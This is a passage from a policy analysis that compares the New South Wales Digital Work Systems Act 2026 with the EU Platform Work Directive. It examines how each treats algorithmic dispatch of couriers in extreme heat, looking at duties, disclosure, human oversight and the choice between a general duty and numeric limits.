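- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking workers' performance,
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance,
- unlawful discrimination.

The act doesn't define "excessive" or "unreasonable". The list omits heat and fatigue, but a company can't treat it as complete because the main duty covers any risk to health. Considering a risk isn't enough to meet that duty. A warehouse operator that considered whether 350 picks an hour was excessive, and recorded that it wasn't, could still be breaching it.

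Section 18 of the 2011 act explains "reasonably practicable", an old phrase in safety law. A business must weigh how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what the business knows or ought to know about the hazard, and which ways of reducing it are available and suitable. It considers cost last, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. For dispatch software, this standard falls between a penalty and a hard constraint. The platform's losses can outweigh the courier's safety only if they are far greater than the risk, and nobody has said how much greater they must be.

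The duty covers more than employees. According to the safety regulator SafeWork NSW's summary, *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, it includes workers whose activities the business influences or directs. A self-employed courier who gets each job from an app fits that description.

Mallesons notes that many commentators think the old duty already covered software, and the state's treasurer told parliament that the aim was to put the matter "beyond doubt". According to Mondaq, Celia Antonovsky, who chairs the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, objects that fatigue and psychological injury are the same risks whether a person or a machine assigns the task. She is right about the hazard, but software changes the scale, since a single badly chosen weight affects every courier in a city. It also keeps a record that a human dispatcher working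 by phone would not.

### Why the duties have not started

The act received assent on 18 February 2026, but only the provisions that let SafeWork NSW write guidelines on union access took effect. The regulator's summary says everything else, including section 21A, will start on a date the government proclaims after the guidelines are out. But Ashurst's *Australia's first specific safety laws* ties only the union access power to the guidelines, and Holding Redlich's *NSW Digital Work Systems Act 2026* (2026) also treats the duties on businesses as able to start before then.

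As of June 2026, SafeWork NSW had no draft of its Digital Work Systems Guidelines. Its *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* sets out two rounds of talks with selected groups, followed by four to six weeks of public consultation on a draft. The start date must be at least a month after the final version is published.

The changes could be repealed before the duties start. The opposition parties have promised to repeal them if they form a government, and the next state election is due in late March 2027. Allowing for four weeks of consultation and a month's wait, SafeWork NSW would have to publish a draft by the end of January for the duties to start before the vote.

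Couriers in Sydney still have some protection in the meantime. SafeWork NSW describes the new wording as a clarification that the existing duty of care applies to digital systems, so a platform that endangers people through its software can already be in breach. The explicit duty on allocation, the list of four risks and the union officials' new power are delayed.

National rules may supersede the New South Wales changes. Most Australian states base their safety statutes on a shared model, and the minister must review the changes if the model comes to cover the same ground. In October 2026 a review of the model laws called for a national strategy on artificial intelligence, including how it allocates and intensifies work, and another on climate change, including extreme heat, according to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement by the ACTU,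 the national union confederation. Climate Control News' *Plan to combat climate hazards* (2026) reports that ministers have since approved work on a plan for climate-safe work, and that about 3,000 Australian workers a year fall ill or are seriously injured because of extreme heat. Both strategies should cover couriers whom software sends out at 40 °C. If officials write them separately, the heat plan could offer only advice such as drinking water, and the artificial intelligence strategy could focus on office surveillance, so that neither limits dispatch in extreme heat.

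### Who can look inside the software

Union officials with a safety entry permit can already enter a workplace when they suspect a breach and inspect any relevant work system, and SafeWork NSW says this includes digital systems. The new power lets them require "reasonable assistance" from the company. This help matters more for software than for visible hazards such as a missing guard rail, because an official learns very little from a dispatch system unless somebody extracts and explains the records.

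The official must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice and follow the guidelines. The company doesn't have to help if doing so would break another law. If it refuses without a reasonable excuse, the maximum fine is 66,770 Australian dollars for a company and 13,310 for an individual. Either side can take a dispute to a SafeWork NSW inspector or the state's Industrial Relations Commission.

Business groups opposed this power more strongly than the duty itself. In *Heavy‑handed AI rules set to slug NSW business* (2026), Business NSW warned that officials would gain access to AI tools, basic scheduling software and company emails, and called for limiting the power to government inspectors. Lander & Rogers, a law firm, points out that officials may need little evidence to "suspect" a breach, and that the systems may be hard to separate from confidential or proprietary information that the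 company has a legal duty to protect. *Digitisation, not dehumanisation*, in The Policymaker, counters that the power applies only to safety concerns and doesn't give unions free rein over sensitive technology.

The trade-secrets objection to disclosure is weak where the question is heat or workload. To find out whether a dispatch system overloads couriers, an official needs the list of assignments with their times and distances, and any hot-weather rules the software applies. The company could also simulate a 40 °C afternoon and show which couriers get which orders. Neither step exposes the prediction models that a competitor would want. The personal-data objection is stronger, because assignment records show where named colleagues went and what they earned, but removing the names would deal with most of it.

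How useful the power is will therefore depend on what counts as reasonable assistance. Business NSW's *New Digital Work Systems Laws* argues that it must mean more than creating a password for the official. Unions could agree for the opposite reason, since they would learn nothing from logging in to a system that nobody explains. The fine is also a weak deterrent, because a large platform whose records showed a serious breach might find it cheaper to refuse.

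Inspectors have their own powers to enter, inspect and issue notices. Holding Redlich expects them to start with education and then rely on improvement notices, which order a business to fix a problem. SafeWork NSW has promised about 20 specialists in psychosocial hazards whose work will include digital systems. If the law affects hundreds of thousands of businesses, as Business NSW says, there would be one specialist for every 10,000 or more.

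### What the European directive gives every courier

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, applies only to companies that use automated systems to organise paid work for customers through an app or website. It does not cover Amazon's warehouse pickers or Gap's sales staff. In this respect it is narrower than the New South Wales act, which covers both warehouses and shops.

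Much of the directive protects anyone who works through a platform, whether or not they are employees. Article 9 requires the platform to explain in writing what its automated systems decide, the main parameters they use and the relative importance of each. Workers get a concise version by their first working day and the full version if they ask. Their representatives must get the details before the platform introduces a system or makes a change that affects working conditions, and labour authorities can demand them at any time.

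Caps are easier to disclose than penalties. A platform can state a cap in one sentence, but if heat were one of Meituan's shifting weights, the most the company could usefully publish would be the target, the manager's offset and the updating formula. Article 9 would still help if an engineer quietly lowered a heat penalty. Couriers would spend longer in the sun, which surely affects working conditions, so the platform would have to tell their representatives before making the change.

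Article 10 requires people to oversee the systems. Platforms must evaluate the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. The overseers need the competence and authority to overrule the software, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. If they find that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent a repeat, which can mean changing or abandoning the system. Only a human may suspend or close an account. Under existing law, Dutch regulators fined Uber 825 million euros in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

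Human oversight works better for slow problems than for heatwaves. Nobody can review each assignment when software assigns work across a whole city every 30 seconds, and an entire summer can pass between two evaluations. An overseer can shut down the app for an afternoon, but only if the company has already decided that heat justifies it.

Under Article 11, a worker can ask for an explanation of any automated decision and discuss it with a person at the company. According to the directive's recitals, a worker who is still dissatisfied can request a review and must get a reasoned reply within two weeks. For an assignment in the heat, the reply will usually arrive after the weather has changed, but it can still provide useful evidence. If the explanation is that the courier was closest and the food would arrive on time, heat played no part in the decision.

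### Whom the safety article leaves out

Article 12 requires platforms to assess the safety and health risks of their automated systems, including accidents and psychosocial and ergonomic harm, and to introduce preventive measures. They must consult workers about this. They also may not use the systems in a way that "puts undue pressure on platform workers" or otherwise endangers their safety or their physical and mental health, as summarised by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work.

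Many couriers are not "platform workers" under the directive. It uses "person performing platform work" for anyone who works through an app, and "platform worker" only for someone who has an employment relationship or whom the law deems to have one. Articles 9 to 11 give rights to the wider group, while Article 12 protects only platform workers. A self-employed courier is therefore entitled to know how the software chooses who rides in the heat, but the directive does not entitle them to a system that avoids putting them in danger.

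Such couriers can gain the protection of the directive's safety article if they are reclassified as employees. Where the facts show that a platform directs and controls them, the law must presume that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Each country decides what counts as direction and control, and the presumption doesn't cover periods before 2 December 2026. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as self-employed. Even if all of them were reclassified, the safety article would still exclude genuinely self-employed workers, although heat affects them in the same way.

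"Undue pressure" has no definition either. The obvious candidates are ratings and rankings that fall when a worker refuses a job. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers told Human Rights Watch researchers in a dozen countries that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised couriers who missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. Low pay also puts pressure on couriers, and a ban on misusing software may not cover it. A survey of about 1,000 couriers in Paris and Bordeaux found that they earned less than 4 euros an hour after expenses. Someone on that income will probably take a sixth order at 40 °C even if there is no penalty for refusing.

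### Where the directive complicates a heat limit

Some of the directive's protections could hinder a well-designed cap. Only a human may restrict an account, and the recitals define a restriction as any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to assignments. Read literally, that could cover software that stops offering orders to a courier after 60 minutes in the heat or logs them off after 12 hours. The sensible reading is that managers make the required human decision when they adopt the rule, and the software only applies it. Governments could remove the doubt by saying so in their national laws. A heat stop that closes a whole area is legally safer because it doesn't single anyone out.

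Article 7 also forbids platforms to process personal data to infer a worker's state of health, which helps protect couriers who seem frail from being dropped. But it also means that a platform may not infer heat exhaustion from a courier's slowing pace, or work out who has a heart condition and needs a lower limit. A cap based on the weather and minutes ridden avoids this problem because it needs no health data, but it has to be low enough to protect vulnerable couriers whom the platform can't identify.

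The directive does help with the problem that each app counts only its own hours. Couriers can have their work data sent directly from one platform to another, and could use that right to let two apps add up their riding time. But the courier has to ask for this, and those who work the longest days across several apps have the least reason to ask.

### Four countries on time

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia implemented the directive by 2 December, according to Haász (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on the news site EUobserver. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. France is drafting its law, which its labour minister has said will be late.

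The four national laws have to include the directive's safety article as a minimum, but they can go further by extending it to self-employed couriers or adding a temperature limit. In Italy, the 2025 Milan rulings against Glovo relied on rules that existed before the new law.

In the other 23 countries, couriers generally can't use the directive against a private platform, because a directive binds governments until they turn it into national law. The Court of Justice can fine a state for delay. It fined Germany 34 million euros in 2025 over a late law on whistle-blowers, and Spain 6.8 million plus 19,700 euros a day over one on work and family life. These fines are small compared with the taxes and contributions that go uncollected across the EU because of misclassification, which the Commission puts at up to 4 billion euros a year. Governments that delay are already losing this revenue,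 so the fines probably won't be what persuades them to act.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted its first convention on platform work at its annual conference in June 2026. The negotiating drafts included duties to tell workers about automated systems and to keep those systems from harming workers' health. They also counted self-employed people as platform workers. The convention binds only the countries that ratify it. Simet and Bacciarelli want EU governments to ratify it, which could matter most for the couriers whom Article 12 omits.

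### Six deliveries at 40 °C

Suppose that an app assigns a courier six 20-minute deliveries between noon and two, when the air temperature is 40 °C. The wet-bulb temperature is 24 °C and the globe temperature is 55 °C, so the WBGT is 31.8 °C, above the ISO limit even for light work. The dispatch system doesn't account for heat. The courier finishes the round dizzy but unharmed.

In Sydney, with section 21A in force, the courier's employment status wouldn't matter. A safety prosecution there can rest on exposure to a serious risk, even if nobody has collapsed. The regulator would first ask for the platform's assessment of whether its software creates excessive workloads. If the platform had never considered heat, that would be easy to show. To prove a breach of the main duty, prosecutors would have to show beyond reasonable doubt that the platform could reasonably have done more.

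They would have a good case on availability, because Bolt switched to cars in Cyprus, and Uber Eats, which also delivers in Sydney, has promised to close its French app under a red alert. Cost is harder to judge. If each delivery earns the platform 7 euros, stopping all six deliveries costs it 42 euros per courier. If one such afternoon in 5,000 would end in a serious heat illness, preventing each illness costs 210,000 euros. If the rate is one in 50,000, the cost is 2.1 million. A court might call the second sum grossly disproportionate but not the first, and nobody has measured the rate for couriers well enough to know which sum is closer. Sending cars would lower the cost in either case.

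In Milan, the outcome depends on the courier's contract. If the courier is an employee, the platform must have assessed the risks of its software, and six trips in such heat with a countdown running look like a strong case of undue pressure. The ban, as EU-OSHA summarises it, has no "reasonably practicable" qualifier. But every bicycle delivery carries some risk, so courts can't apply the ban literally and will have to decide how much risk is too much, in a weighing like the Australian one. If the courier is self-employed, they can demand the list of parameters and an explanation of the sixth order. They would then have to win employee status before Article 12 applied, or rely on other Italian law.

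The directive would not yet give a self-employed courier in Paris any of this. The platforms' own heat stop wouldn't help either, because it starts at 14:00, after the sixth meal has arrived.

| | New South Wales | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any business that uses a digital work system | Platforms that organise work through an app or website |
| Whose safety | All workers, including contractors | Workers who are, or count as, employees |
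| Standard | No risk from allocation, so far as is reasonably practicable | No undue pressure or danger from automated systems |
| Access | Permit-holding union officials and inspectors | Written disclosure to workers and their representatives; authorities on request |
| Position in December 2026 | Duties still to start | Four of 27 states met the deadline |

### A general duty or a number

The six deliveries would be an easy case under a numerical rule. If the law barred riding above a WBGT of 30 °C, an inspector would need only the weather reading and the assignment log. Proving a violation of the general duty requires experts, and the company can hire its own. Washington State relied on a general duty in its case against Amazon and lost.

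Numerical limits also suit software, because an engineer can write a threshold into a dispatch system as a hard constraint but can't program "reasonably practicable". A company under a general duty therefore has to pick its own number or leave the duty out of the software. Mallesons advises employers to determine what counts as an excessive workload, and why. If they follow that advice, each will have a threshold and a written reason for it, and an inspector could compare couriers in two cities who work under different thresholds. According to LSJ, the journal of the state's law society, compliance will probably depend partly on whether a company can explain how its system allocates work. However, a platform could set its threshold at a level that loses it few orders, then find reasons to justify it.

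A general duty requires employers to consider risks that a numerical limit leaves out. A heat threshold does nothing about ozone, hills or a 15-kilogram load, and a limit on hours didn't stop American truck drivers from speeding to make up the time. The duty also becomes stricter as knowledge improves, because it depends on what a business ought to know, whereas a numerical limit stays the same until a legislature or regulator changes it. Companies also tend to treat a limit as permission to go right up to it, so if the limit is 60 minutes, software that maximises deliveries will push as many couriers as it can to 59 minutes.

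Business groups are right that vague duties are hard on honest companies. A restaurant owner with a rota app can't easily tell what workload a judge would call excessive, and can't afford the advice that a platform can. A numerical limit would address that complaint, but Business NSW mainly asked for delay, national consistency and narrower access. Vague rules can also benefit companies with good lawyers, because they are harder to enforce.

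The two approaches work better together, with the numeric limit as the default and the general safety duty still in force. US aviation rules already work something like this for pilots' duty limits. New South Wales could do the same through a code of practice. Safety regulators there already issue such codes for hazards such as fatigue, and courts can use them as evidence of what is reasonably practicable. A code for couriers might say that platforms should assign no riding above a WBGT of 30 °C and no more than 60 minutes of riding in two hours above 28 °C. A platform that wanted to send someone out at 31.8 °C would have to produce data showing that the trip was safe, perhaps because it lasted five minutes in the shade. EU governments that have yet to write their laws could include the same default.
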